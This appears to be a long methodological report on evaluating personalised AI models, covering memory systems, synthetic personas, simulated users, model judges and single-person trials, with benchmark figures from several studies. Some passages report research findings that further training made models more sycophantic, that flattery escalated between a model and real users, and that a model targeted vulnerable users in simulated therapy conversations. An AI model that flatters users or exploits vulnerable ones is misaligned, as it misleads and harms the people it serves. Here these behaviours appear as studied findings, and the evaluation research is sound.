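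A test can also credit an assistant for following preferences the user has since dropped. The nurse wants drills on drug interactions only until her exam. If the test period ends in May, an assistant that never updates its profile loses no points. LUNAR can't detect this fault, because its users' profiles stay fixed for all twelve weeks. AlpsBench tests updating, but with new conversations that a model wrote. In LaMP, a person's most recent item was at least as useful as the most similar one for predicting citations and film tags, which suggests that an item's age matters. Reporting a score for each month, instead of one average, would show whether an assistant is falling behind the user's current preferences.

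An assistant can also remember a lot about someone and use it poorly. Xiao and colleagues added separate memory systems to GPT-4.1-mini and measured both how well it remembered information and how well it used it.

| | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With Mem0 | With EverMemOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the user's information it recorded | 36% | 69% | 93% |
| Applied facts about the user correctly | 41% | 26% | 72% |
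| Followed implied preferences | 50% | 41% | 79% |
| Kept role-play apart from real life | 26% | 16% | 17% |
| Emotional fit of English answers (1–5) | 2.79 | 1.88 | 2.68 |

Mem0 nearly doubled the share of information recorded, but the answers got worse on all four measures of use. EverMemOS improved two of those measures but made the assistant more likely to treat fiction as fact, for example by putting a student's details in the CV of a professional who had once played a student in a story. Only 5% of what EverMemOS recorded matched the annotators' list. When the researchers gave the model only the correct memories, its emotional score rose to 3.21, so the irrelevant memories probably caused much of the harm.

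The hardest problem is that a record shows what a person did, which may be a habit or a compromise rather than what they wanted. Suppose a nurse orders noodles at midnight because the hospital canteen has closed. An assistant that learns from her orders may keep recommending noodles on her days off.

Her emails show how far this can distort a score. She apologises constantly in emails to her manager, and in March she tells the assistant that she wants to stop. In April, tired and in a hurry, she writes to her manager without the assistant's help: "Sorry to bother you again, but could I possibly swap my Friday shift?" The evaluator later uses that email as a test item, and two assistants each draft their own version from her history.

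- Assistant A writes "Sorry to bother you, but could I possibly swap Friday?"
- Assistant B writes "Can I swap my Friday shift, please?"

All ten of A's words appear in her thirteen, so A scores 20/23, or 0.87. B shares five words with her and scores 10/20, or 0.50. The assistant that reproduces the style she asked to lose therefore gets the higher score. Searching her record for preferences might not help either, because a model given 300 apologetic emails and one request to be blunter could easily infer that she likes a tentative tone.

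Before scoring anything, the evaluator can ask her to review the test items and rewrite any she wouldn't want an assistant to imitate. She changes this one to "Can I swap my Friday shift?"

| | Overlap with what she sent | Overlap with what she wishes she had sent |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Assistant B | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Correcting thirty or forty items would take her an evening. She should do it without seeing the assistants' drafts, which might influence what she says she wanted. Her corrections can be wrong too, since people sometimes describe a style they admire and then can't bring themselves to use it. If she later uses assistant B and puts the apologies back into every draft before sending it, the evaluator should ask her again what she wants.

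## Testing with synthetic personas and simulated users

Correcting a few dozen test items takes the nurse an evening, and few users would do that for every new version of an assistant. Many evaluators invent their users instead. A synthetic persona is an invented user profile with assigned preferences, usually written by a language model. A simulated user is a language model that plays a real or invented user in a test conversation.

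### Why evaluators invent users

The most obvious reason to use invented users is privacy, since researchers can publish everything about them. The nurse's emails mention patients and colleagues, so she can't share them with researchers, let alone have them published for others to check. *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) points out that records covering several years and many parts of someone's life are extremely scarce, partly because of such constraints.

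Real participants also have to be paid for each test. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues paid 530 people £12 an hour, about £5,500 in all. Testing the next version of an assistant with the same people would cost as much again, and they would have to agree to return.

The third advantage of invented users is that the evaluator knows their preferences. A real person's record may show habits or compromises, like the nurse's midnight noodles, and the evaluator has to guess which. With an invented user, the evaluator first writes a preference, such as "avoids spicy food because of a stomach condition", then generates a history from which an assistant should be able to infer it. Because the evaluator defines the preference, no result can show that the evaluator misunderstood what this user wanted.

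### Building a test step by step

*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind for assistants that carry out everyday tasks.

1. **Profile.** The researchers took age, gender, ethnicity and similar details from 1,500 real people in 75 countries. Everything else about each user is invented.
2. **Hidden preferences.** A language model wrote preferences to fit those details in up to 20 areas, such as music, flights and restaurants. It left out areas that would not interest the user.
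3. **History.** A model then wrote summaries of the user's past dealings with an assistant, based on those preferences.
4. **Task.** There are 111 tasks. Most concern one area, such as booking a restaurant, but 25 combine several, such as a flight, a hotel and a rental car. Each comes with a situation, including the user's location and the time of day.
5. **Conversation.** Claude 3 Sonnet plays the user, with the profile in its prompt. The assistant may receive all, some or none of the information about the user. The conversation ends when the simulated user treats the task as complete, or after 20 turns (30 for combined tasks).
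6. **Score.** A second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads the profile and the conversation. It records whether the assistant completed the task and scores personalisation from 1 to 4.

The profiles and tasks make 122,133 combinations. To reduce computation, Zhao and colleagues used only 50 of the profiles, which gave about 4,100 conversations per assistant. The seven assistants completed 89–96% of the single-area tasks, but their average personalisation scores were only 1.9 to 2.3, so an assistant can complete a task such as booking a table without taking into account who it is for.

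The researchers also varied the information one assistant received about the user. Its score on single-area tasks was 2.13 with no information, 2.16 with demographic details and 2.59 with summaries of past interactions. They conclude that developers should prioritize memory of past interactions over fixed profiles. That may be right, but this test probably exaggerates the benefit. A model wrote the summaries from the same preferences that the judge uses for marking, so they in effect told the assistant what the judge would look for. A real history also includes details that don't reflect the user's preferences.

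A more basic concern is that the invented users may be too consistent. Zhao and colleagues wanted each user's tastes to be plausible for that user's age and cultural background, and they checked 100 profiles by hand. Real people often have tastes that their age wouldn't predict, and those people have the most to gain from personalisation. The tiny improvement from demographic details suggests that the assistant didn't score well merely by guessing from stereotypes, but it doesn't show how well the assistant would serve someone who doesn't fit them.

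### What other benchmarks add

PersonaBench, another 2025 test, asks models questions about invented users' private documents. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, object that this only requires a model to find isolated facts among irrelevant material. Their benchmark, RealPref, tests whether models can recognise preferences that users express indirectly. It has 100 invented users, each with ten preferences and three more that follow from those ten.

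Each of the original preferences appears in four forms. A user may state it outright, mention it while discussing something else, or imply it through tone, for instance by wondering how anyone drags themselves onto a treadmill every day. The fourth and hardest form spreads the evidence over several conversations. For example, the user is willing to try the gym, later admits they can't stick to it, and then says a dance class felt great.

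Models such as GPT-5 did worse as the hints became less direct and as more unrelated conversation was added. The performance of some weaker models hardly changed, apparently because they made little use of preferences in any form. For the two indirect forms, people who saw only the relevant conversations identified the preference in 96–98% of cases, so the hints were enough to identify it.

Guo and colleagues also gave a model the multiple-choice questions without any user history, a check that every such benchmark needs. Random guessing would score about 25%, but the model scored 56%. In one question, three options describe a fixed exercise routine and the fourth suggests community dance events, so a model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user. When the researchers turned the options into separate true-or-false questions, the model scored 55%, close to the 50%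 expected by chance.

In LifeSim, Duan and colleagues add circumstances by giving 120 simulated users ten events each, tied to real records of people's movements, with times, places and weather. The simulator models each user as having beliefs about the situation, a set of possible desires and an intention chosen from among them. Users state some of what they want and leave the rest implicit. GPT-5 satisfied 77% of explicit intentions and 49% of implicit ones. Most models showed a gap of more than 20 points between recognising explicit and implicit intentions.

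*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can act on what it has learned about a user. Its 56 invented users have more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appear, change or lapse between tasks. The assistant has to order deliveries, find shops and arrange travel with 66 software tools. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50% of attempts, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 34% of tasks.

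Chen and colleagues wrote the preferences themselves, so they could also give models the correct list. Even with it, Claude scored only 51% and DeepSeek 53%, so finding out what the user wants was only part of the difficulty. Models often chose popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the user. Some failures may also come from GPT-4.1, which both simulates the user and grades the results.

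| | What it adds | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaLens | Whole conversations about everyday tasks | Assistants complete most tasks but tailor them little |
| PersonaBench | Invented private documents | Models struggle to answer questions about the user from them |
| RealPref | Preferences expressed directly or indirectly | Stronger models do worse with indirect hints and longer histories |
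| LifeSim | Events, places and unstated intentions | Models often miss what users leave unsaid |
| VitaBench 2.0 | Changing preferences and tasks that need tools | Models fail about half the time even with the correct preferences |

These tests are good at locating faults. If an assistant books a steakhouse for an invented vegetarian, it could make the same mistake with a real one. But the tests don't show that a real person would prefer the assistant with the higher score. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing RealPref as a controlled diagnostic test rather than a complete simulation of real users.

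### Personalised models and the people they were trained on

Kirk and colleagues put that question to real people. In 2023, 1,500 people in the original PRISM study, whose demographic details PersonaLens borrows, described how they wanted an AI to behave and each gave about 45 ratings to answers from 21 language models. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to judge four new models without knowing which was which. When they saw their old descriptions, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

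All four models were versions of Llama, Meta's freely available language model.

- The generic model was Llama as Meta released it.
- The prompted model received a description of the user as text. For some participants this contained only demographic details, and for others it also had a summary of their 2023 preferences.
- The pooled model had further training on everybody's 2023 ratings.
- The individual model had the same training, but with a record of who gave each rating.

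The training works on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, by reducing

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−β(g₁ − g₂)))]

Here g₁ is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of writing the preferred answer to the original model's, g₂ is the same for the rejected answer, and β limits how far the trained model drifts from the original. The expression in square brackets is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with g₁ and g₂ in place of the models' scores.

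For the individual model, Kirk and colleagues also placed a user code in front of each request. The code takes up the space of ten tokens (short pieces of text) and consists of numbers that training adjusts for that person. Each user's code is a different mixture of components shared by all users. Part of the training uses a neutral code so that the model also works for people it wasn't trained on.

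Participants talked to all four models about a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing.

| | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Chosen as best first reply | Weekly price compared with generic | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | +5.78 | 31.8% | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | +4.33 | 28.5% | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
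| Generic | 0 | 22.0% | 0 | 306 characters |
| Prompted | −3.61 | 17.7% | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

The pooled model, which had no information about who was asking, achieved three-quarters of the individual model's advantage over the generic one. Training on a person's own feedback added only the remaining 1.46 points. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences. They also point out that the pooled model may already have been partly tailored, because it could learn which answers suit which kinds of request, and participants may have returned to the topics they had raised two years earlier.

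Participants liked the prompted model less than the generic model, which had no information about them. This result is more surprising, since most products personalise by adding text to the prompt. Most of the gap seems to come from shorter answers. The prompted model's first replies were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, and participants preferred longer replies, with each extra 100 characters multiplying the odds of winning by 1.57. The length difference alone would therefore multiply the prompted model's odds by about 0.82, close to the actual figure of 0.80. When the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant, while the individual model kept an advantage over the generic one. They used small models and simple prompts, so the finding may not carry over to the prompts and memory systems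 in commercial assistants.

Further training also made the models more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63, as scored by a language model. Among replies of similar length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. At that rate, the 0.50-point increase would correspond to about 1.1 rating points, not much less than the whole benefit of individual training. This association doesn't show that sycophancy caused the higher ratings, and specific, concrete answers were associated with a larger increase in ratings than sycophancy was.

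Participants' behavior often didn't match their stated preferences, but it also leaned towards the individual model. They wrote to it first somewhat more often than to the generic one.

### The same experiment with simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, their description of how an AI should behave and their account of their values. In one version, GPT-4o read the real person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

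To compare two rankings of four models, the researchers used Kendall's tau. Four models make six pairs, and

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. The study also compared the models' overall scores across all participants, real and simulated.

| | Correlation of overall scores | Average tau for one person | Named the person's favourite |
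|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | – | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The last row compares each person's ratings with their own ranking from the same session. The two put about 79% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-4o matched the person's ranking on 61% of pairs when it read the real conversations and on about 56% when it held its own conversations.

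A simulator can reproduce the crowd's verdict and still be nearly useless about individuals because its mistakes cancel out. Suppose that 60 of 100 users prefer assistant A and 40 prefer B. A simulator ignores everything about each user and picks A at random 60% of the time. On average, the results look like this:

| | Simulator picks A | Simulator picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prefers A | 36 | 24 | 60 |
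| User prefers B | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The simulator's totals are exactly right, with 60 votes for A and 40 for B, but it is right about only 52 of the 100 users. The totals don't show its 48 errors because the 24 users it wrongly assigns to A offset the 24 it wrongly assigns to B.

GPT-4o's preference for certain positions cancels out in the same way. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position only 7.2%. The researchers shuffled the positions, so no model gained from this over nearly 2,000 trials. But in any single trial, position could easily outweigh everything in the person's profile.

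The high correlations are also less impressive than they look, because each is calculated from only four models. The odds that Kirk and colleagues report imply that roughly 33% of participants ranked the individual model first, 31% the pooled one, 20% the generic one and 16% the prompted one. A simulation that swapped the first two figures would still have a 0.98 correlation with the real results. The version of GPT-4o that read the real conversations scored 0.99 even though it put those two models in the wrong order, and whether individual training beats pooled training is the question that matters most here.

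The same percentages imply that a program that always named the individual model as the favourite would be right about a third of the time. GPT-4o was right 32.3% of the time when it held its own conversations, so the information about each person seems to have helped it very little. Reading the person's actual conversations helped more.

### How simulated users differ in conversation

One reason for the drop from 0.22 to 0.11 may be that GPT-4o didn't talk like the people it was playing. A language model scored messages from real and simulated users on a scale of 1 to 10. Real users averaged 7.3 for naturalness and 1.2 for sycophancy towards the assistant, while simulated users averaged 2.3 and 3.4. Simulated users wrote polished paragraphs about universal basic income and work–life balance, whereas real users wrote in fragments and brought up abortion, immigration and recent news.

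Simulated users also tended to repeat details from their profiles word for word. In tests like PersonaLens, the simulated user's prompt contains the preferences the assistant is supposed to satisfy, so if the simulated user recites them, an assistant with no memory of the user can still satisfy them.

The assistant also responded differently to the two kinds of user. With real people, flattery grew on both sides, and the model tended to be more flattering in its next reply when the user became more flattering. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less flattering. An evaluator who used these simulated users to look for growing mutual flattery could miss the problem entirely.

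People who only read simulated conversations may not notice such faults. Three annotators gave GPT-4o's messages in Duan and colleagues' LifeSim an average of 91 out of 100 for naturalness. LifeSim uses a more elaborate simulator, which may partly explain the good score. But its users are invented, so the annotators had no real person's messages for comparison and could judge only whether someone might plausibly write that way.

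### Newer simulators

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues describe their method as widely used but relatively naive. Newer models have some of the same faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on tasks from τ-bench, a test of assistants that use software tools. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration, so the assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave more positive feedback than people did. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) adds that a simulated user in τ-bench can't decide against the goal in its instructions, whereas a real shopper can change their mind and leave.

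In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a simulator trained on real conversations came closer than role-playing models to real users' typing errors, message lengths and ways of ending a conversation. Assistants that learned from more human-like simulators also performed better on a separate test. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) tries to capture how a particular user behaves, and uses a language model to score the resemblance. When comparing pairs of simulations, the authors' own judgments agreed with the model's 80.5% of the time where its scores differed by one point, and 97.4% where they differed by three or more.

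A simulator that types like the nurse may still make different choices and react differently to the assistant. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) distinguishes between matching the level of a behaviour and matching how it changes with the assistant. Suppose real users object to 30% of replies that challenge them and 10% of replies that agree with them, while a simulator objects to 20% of each. If the two kinds of reply are equally common, the overall rate is 20% for both real users and the simulator. Yet an evaluator who used this simulator to compare a blunt assistant with a flattering one would find no difference in how often users object.

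### When to use a simulated user

Simulated users are well suited to checks that don't depend on anyone's taste. An evaluator can use them to test whether an assistant remembers an allergy, notices a changed preference, or breaks down after 50 conversations. They also allow tests that would be wrong to run on people, such as the harmful therapy conversations in which Williams and colleagues found a model targeting vulnerable users. They can also help evaluators discard clearly weak versions of an assistant before real people spend time on the rest, since GPT-4o recovered the large differences in *PRISM-X*.

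Simulated users can't show whether the nurse would be better off with assistant A or B, and they can't settle small differences between good assistants, even for a whole population. Running more simulations can make a wrong answer look more certain. If the nurse prefers B in 60% of comparisons but her simulated counterpart prefers A in 55%, then 10,000 simulated comparisons will wrongly favor A, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Emotional conversations need particular caution because real participants in *PRISM-X* differed most from one another on that topic, while the simulated ones stayed much alike.

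An evaluator who still wants a simulated nurse should first test it against the real one. Her six weeks of blind comparisons provide 200 choices. The evaluator can give the simulator the first 100 and have it predict the rest. Each pair should be shown in both orders, and any pick that changes with the order should count as a failure. If she chose B in 60 of the last 100, a program that always picks B would get 60 right, so the simulator has to do clearly better than that. A score of 65 wouldn't be enough, because the margin of error with 100 comparisons is about ten points either way. Passing would show only that the simulator can predict her choices between these two assistants, so the evaluator would have to check it again for a third.

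## Using a model to judge on the user's behalf

A model judge is a language model that scores answers in place of a person. It reads the nurse's request, one or two answers and some information about her, then returns a score or picks a winner. Unlike a simulated nurse, it doesn't have to talk like her. It can compare thousands of answers overnight, which no user would do, but its verdicts are useful only if they are close to hers.

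### What the judge reads

The information about the user can be a profile, a history or a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer should contain. Hong and colleagues turn each user's seven traits into a short profile, such as a well-educated adult in a major city who uses AI heavily and tends to be critical. Wang and colleagues mainly use each user's history of ratings, which a model condenses into notes on what separates a 3 from a 4, and a 4 from a 5, for that user. The judge first checks whether a new reply deserves at least a 4 and, if it does, whether it deserves a 5.

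Developers can instruct a general-purpose chat model to act as the judge, or train a model on people's choices. Hong and colleagues compared both on 800 pairs of answers, each with a real user's choice. They inferred some of these choices by assuming that a user who asked for a new answer preferred the new one. Without a profile of the user, 18 general-purpose models matched the user's choice on 55–65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained judge matched it on 77%. Having four of the general-purpose models reason for longer improved only one of them.

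### Knowing the user or recognising a good answer

A judge can match the nurse's choice because it has worked out what she wants, or because one answer is so much better that almost anyone would pick it. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two. In Hong and colleagues' test, ten hired annotators who saw the conversations but no profiles picked the user's choice 83% of the time. The trained judge reached 82% with the profile. A judge can therefore score high on this test without knowing the user, though people had checked the pairs before release, which may have removed the most unusual choices.

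Judges can also mistake a familiar tone for knowledge of the user. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B answer 100 requests without any information about the user. A judge rated how personalised the answers were on a ten-point scale, and the average was 1.9. When they told the model to write as if it knew the user well, the average rose to 8.9, although the model still had no information. Giving the judge a list of traits to check against reduced the effect, and the two averages were then 4.9 and 5.5. But a much smaller model, also with no information about the user, averaged only 3.4 against such lists, so the judge was still scoring better writing as personalisation.

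### Swapping in the wrong profile

An evaluator can test whether a judge uses the user's profile by giving it a wrong one. Hong and colleagues had assistants answer each request twice, once with the profile and once without. A judge with no profile preferred the answer written without one in 62.5% of comparisons. With the true profile, it preferred that answer in 54.8%, a shift of 7.7 percentage points towards the personalised answers. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that shift, so about 4.4 points depended on having the right profile, while the other 3.3 appeared even with the wrong one.

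Scrambling the profiles left 43% of the shift in place, so Hong and colleagues go too far in concluding that the shift comes from matching profiles to users and not from the mere presence of profile text. Some of that 43% may still be a genuine effect of matching, because a scrambled profile can be right by accident. For example, about two-thirds of these users rarely or never rate answers. In a separate test on the 800 pairs, adding an empty profile changed the judge's accuracy by only 0.1 points, while reversing all seven traits changed it by 7.3. The right profile accounted for 66% of the shift for users who often give feedback, but only 34% for those who give none.

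The same control works for a single user. Suppose a judge matches the nurse's choices on 62 of 100 pairs with no profile, 68 with a stranger's profile and 74 with hers. Only the six-point gain over the stranger's profile is evidence that the judge has learned something about her. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) calculates the gain from personal reward models by subtracting the accuracy obtained with other users' preferences. The stranger should preferably be another night-shift nurse, since a judge could easily do better with our nurse's profile than with a retired farmer's just from information about her job.

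### Assigning preferences at random

Spohn and colleagues designed their test to cancel out the judge's general tastes. Their simulated users have traits that show in their writing, such as enthusiasm or anxiety, and a random mapping determines what kind of answer users with each trait want. Enthusiastic writers may want persuasive answers in one run of the test and dislike them in the next, so an assistant can't succeed by relying on stereotypes. It has to learn the mapping from feedback on other simulated users, then infer a new user's traits from their messages.

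The judge doesn't rate personalisation at all. It scores narrow qualities, such as how elaborate or how gentle an answer is, and the benchmark combines those scores according to what the user wants. With two qualities, the reward is

reward = c₁J₁ + c₂J₂

where J₁ and J₂ are the judge's scores for elaborateness and gentleness. Each c is +1 if the user likes that quality and −1 if the user dislikes it, and a coin toss decides which.

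Suppose an unpersonalised assistant gives everyone the same answer, which scores 8 for elaborateness and 6 for gentleness. A personalised assistant writes that way only for users who like those qualities. For other users, it lowers elaborateness to 3 or gentleness to 2.

| What the user likes | Reward for the same answer | Reward for an adapted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate and gentle | 8 + 6 = 14 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
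| Elaborate, not gentle | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Gentle, not elaborate | −8 + 6 = −2 | −3 + 6 = 3 |
| Neither | −8 − 6 = −14 | −3 − 2 = −5 |
| Average | 0 | 4.5 |

If a biased judge adds two points to every elaborateness score, the rewards for the same answer become 16, 4, −4 and −16, which still average zero. The adapted answers still average 4.5, because the bias raises the scores of elaborate and brief answers equally.

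When the answer doesn't depend on the coin toss, the average of c × J equals the average of c times the average of J, which is zero because the average of c is zero. This holds for every quality, however biased the judge is. The win rate between two unpersonalised answers is similarly 50%, because reversing all of a user's preferences also reverses the winner.

The zero is an average over many mappings, so a single mapping can favour an unpersonalised assistant by luck. Spohn and colleagues therefore averaged over ten. Their best method was to guess one preferred style from two of the user's messages and tell the model to write in it. Users for whom this beat the unpersonalised model outnumbered those for whom it did worse by 1.79 to 1. The ratio rose to 2.21 with four messages and was 2.88 when the researchers supplied the true preference.

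This is good evidence that a system can learn what users want, but the users were invented, their tastes were arbitrary, and a language model wrote their messages. Real people's tastes aren't arbitrary, and an assistant may be right to guess that someone who writes curtly wants short answers. An evaluator also can't assign the nurse's preferences at random. The evaluator can still use the narrow questions by having the judge score how long or how gentle an answer is, then combining the scores according to what the nurse has said she likes.

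### Scoring on the user's own scale

A judge may rank replies correctly but use the rating scale differently from the user. Wang and colleagues test two corrections for this, both based on the user's past ratings from other kinds of task. If the judge's scores for a set of replies average 4.2 and the user's past ratings average 3.4, the simpler correction subtracts 0.8 from each score and rounds the result. The other keeps only the judge's ranking and assigns scores in the same proportions as the user's past ratings. If a fifth of those ratings were 2s and none were lower, the lowest-ranked fifth of the new replies get a 2.

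In a test of the corrections on 20 users, a judge with no notes on the user scored 0.07 for agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding notes raised the score to 0.28, and either correction raised it further to about 0.34. Across all 90 users, a much cruder method ranked replies almost as well as the full judge. It copied the score the user had given to the most similar past reply, and its rank correlation with the user's ratings was 0.35, compared with 0.37 for the full judge. The full judge was better mainly at detecting replies that disappointed the user.

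Both corrections rely on the new replies being about as good as the old ones. If assistant A's scores average 4.2 and B's average 4.6, correcting each set separately brings both averages to about 3.4 and erases the difference. An evaluator comparing assistants has to convert both sets with the same fixed rule, as Wang and colleagues do when they compare models.

### Which humans the judge agrees with

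Papers often justify using a model judge by reporting that it agrees with humans, but those humans are seldom the users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its judge and human annotators preferred the same answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. Both scored the answers against personalised rubrics, so their agreement shows that the judge can apply a rubric but doesn't show that the rubric describes what the user wants. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), two annotators followed the same guidelines as the judge. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) used other language models to check whether its judge had followed instructions.

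Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, asked three volunteers which of two outputs better fitted a stated preference, such as one for short answers. The majority agreed with the model judge on about 76% of single answers and 73% of tutoring conversations. No one in the test was judging an answer to their own request by their own preferences. Many of the requests came from real people in the PRISM study, but the researchers assigned the preferences and reworded the requests to express them, and the tutoring students were simulated.

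| | Whose judgement | What they judged | Agreement with the model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Annotators | Fit to a rubric | 97.5% of pairs |
| *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* | Two annotators | Severity of errors, under shared guidelines | 0.87 (weighted kappa) |
| Shen and colleagues | Three volunteers | Fit to an assigned preference | About 76% and 73% of pairs |
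| Hong and colleagues | The users | Their own choices | 82% of pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | The users | Their own ratings | 0.36 (correlation) |

The measures and tasks differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Still, the two highest figures come from tests where the humans and the judge worked from the same written instructions. Only the last two rows concern the people the assistants were serving.

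### When the judge is unsure

A user's profile may not contain what a judge needs. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) asked language models to predict which of two responses a real user would prefer, given a description of that user. They found the predictions unreliable and attributed this to the description often having little bearing on the question, a problem they call persona sparsity. For example, it is hard to tell from the nurse's age and education whether she wants three lines or three paragraphs about beta blockers.

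One study's remedy was to have the judge state how certain it was. When it reported high certainty, it was right more than 80% of the time and did better than people who were also judging on someone else's behalf. An evaluator could therefore keep the high-certainty judgments and discard the rest.

Later work has tried to give the judge better evidence about the user. Wang and colleagues replaced the bare description with notes on past ratings, and *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) simulates individual evaluators from examples of their judgements. Neither Wang and colleagues' judge nor Hong and colleagues' can abstain. Hong and colleagues also count a tie as an error, so a judge that can't separate two answers gets the same score as one that picks the wrong answer.

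Discarding uncertain verdicts creates a selection bias like the one in voluntary ratings. A judge is probably most confident when one answer is better for nearly everyone, and least confident when the choice depends on this user's tastes. If the evaluator counts only the confident verdicts, the comparison will leave out many of the cases that personalisation is for, so the user has to decide those cases.

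### Checking a judge against its user

The nurse's 200 blind comparisons of assistants A and B can be used to test the judge. The evaluator builds the judge's profile of her only from material that predates the comparisons, and doesn't show her the judge's verdicts. The evaluator then runs the judge on every pair in both orders and records its verdicts and stated certainty. In Hong and colleagues' pilot, reversing the order changed 9.3% of verdicts, and the evaluator should treat any pair where this happens as uncertain.

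The judge should agree with her about as often as she agrees with herself. She judged 40 of the pairs again a week later. Suppose she made the same choice on 32 of them, or 80%. A judge that matches 80% of her first choices then predicts them about as well as asking her again would. Suppose the results for the 200 pairs are as follows.

| Judge's certainty | Pairs | Matches with her choice | Who decides in future |
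|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 70 (88%) | The judge |
| Medium | 60 | 43 (72%) | The nurse |
| Low | 60 | 32 (53%) | The nurse |

Overall the judge matches her on 145 pairs, or 73%, which isn't good enough to replace her. In the high-certainty group it matches her on 88%, with a margin of error of about seven points, so even the low end reaches 80%. The 80% standard is lenient, because she probably also makes the same choice twice more often on easy pairs. The evaluator should also check the rule on new pairs, since a cut-off chosen to fit one sample usually does a little worse on another.

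The nurse should decide when the judge is uncertain, as well as when the request is of a kind the sample didn't include, when a new model replaces the judge, or when she says her needs have changed. She should also keep judging a random tenth of the cases where the judge is confident, without seeing its verdicts, so that the evaluator notices if the two start to disagree more often. Questions of fact, such as whether a dose is safe, should go to a pharmacist.

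A judge can also reduce her work without deciding anything alone. It scores a very large number of pairs, she scores a random sample of them, and the evaluator uses her answers to correct the judge's total. With the best weighting, the number of comparisons she has to make falls to

(1 − ρ²) × the number needed without a judge

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's picks and hers. If both pick B 60% of the time and agree on 76% of pairs, as Shen and colleagues' judge did with volunteers, ρ is 0.5. She would then need about 146 comparisons instead of 194 to detect her preference. With 90% agreement, ρ is 0.79 and she would need about 72.

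## Running a controlled experiment on one person

Blind comparisons show which assistant's answers the nurse prefers, but not which assistant teaches her more pharmacology. That depends on what happens when she works with one assistant for a whole evening, and she can't repeat the same evening with the other.

An evaluator can get around this by estimating the average difference across many evenings instead of the difference on a single evening. Each evening, chance decides whether the nurse studies with A or B. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, calls this average difference a recurring individual treatment effect. It averages over periods in one person's life, whereas an ordinary trial averages over people. An N-of-1 trial is an experiment in which one person receives two or more treatments in random order, several times each.

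Doctors have run such trials since the 1980s. According to *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024), doctors had always tried one drug after another on the same patient, but placebo effects, patients' wish to please and the natural course of the illness could make a drug look better or worse than it was. A user who tries a new assistant for a week has similar problems. The week may have been easy, and she may want to justify the subscription.

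### Designing the trial

"Is B better for me?" is too vague to test, but the nurse could test whether she scores higher on an evening quiz after an hour's study with B than after an hour with A. To find out whether memory helps, she would compare one assistant with memory on and off, so that nothing else differed.

Companies update their models, sometimes without telling users, so assistant B may change between week one and week three. Developers can often request a fixed version of a model. A user who can't do this should note the version each day, if the company shows it, and treat an update as the start of a new trial.

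**The outcome.** *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2024) explains that these trials suit treatments that work and wear off quickly. The nurse's exam is therefore a poor outcome, since she sits it only once. Instead, her tutor writes sixteen ten-mark quizzes, one for each class of drugs she has yet to study. If each period lasts several weeks, the outcome could also be progress on personal goals, scored as in rehabilitation.

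Some drug classes are harder than others, and this variation could easily hide the difference between the assistants. So before the trial begins, the tutor sorts the sixteen topics into eight pairs of similar difficulty.

**The length of a period.** A period has to be long enough for the assistant to have an effect and short enough for the nurse to switch many times. In one trial that Konigorski and colleagues describe, people with chronic pain chose two treatments to compare. They took each treatment two to four times, for one or two weeks at a time, and scored themselves every day. The nurse can use one-day periods because she takes a quiz the same evening.

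The number of switches matters as well as the number of measurements. Konigorski and colleagues report that people who seem to respond to a treatment the first time they switch often don't respond the second time. If the nurse used A for eight days and then B for eight, she would have sixteen scores but only one switch, and she couldn't separate the effect of B from that of anything else that changed in the second eight days.

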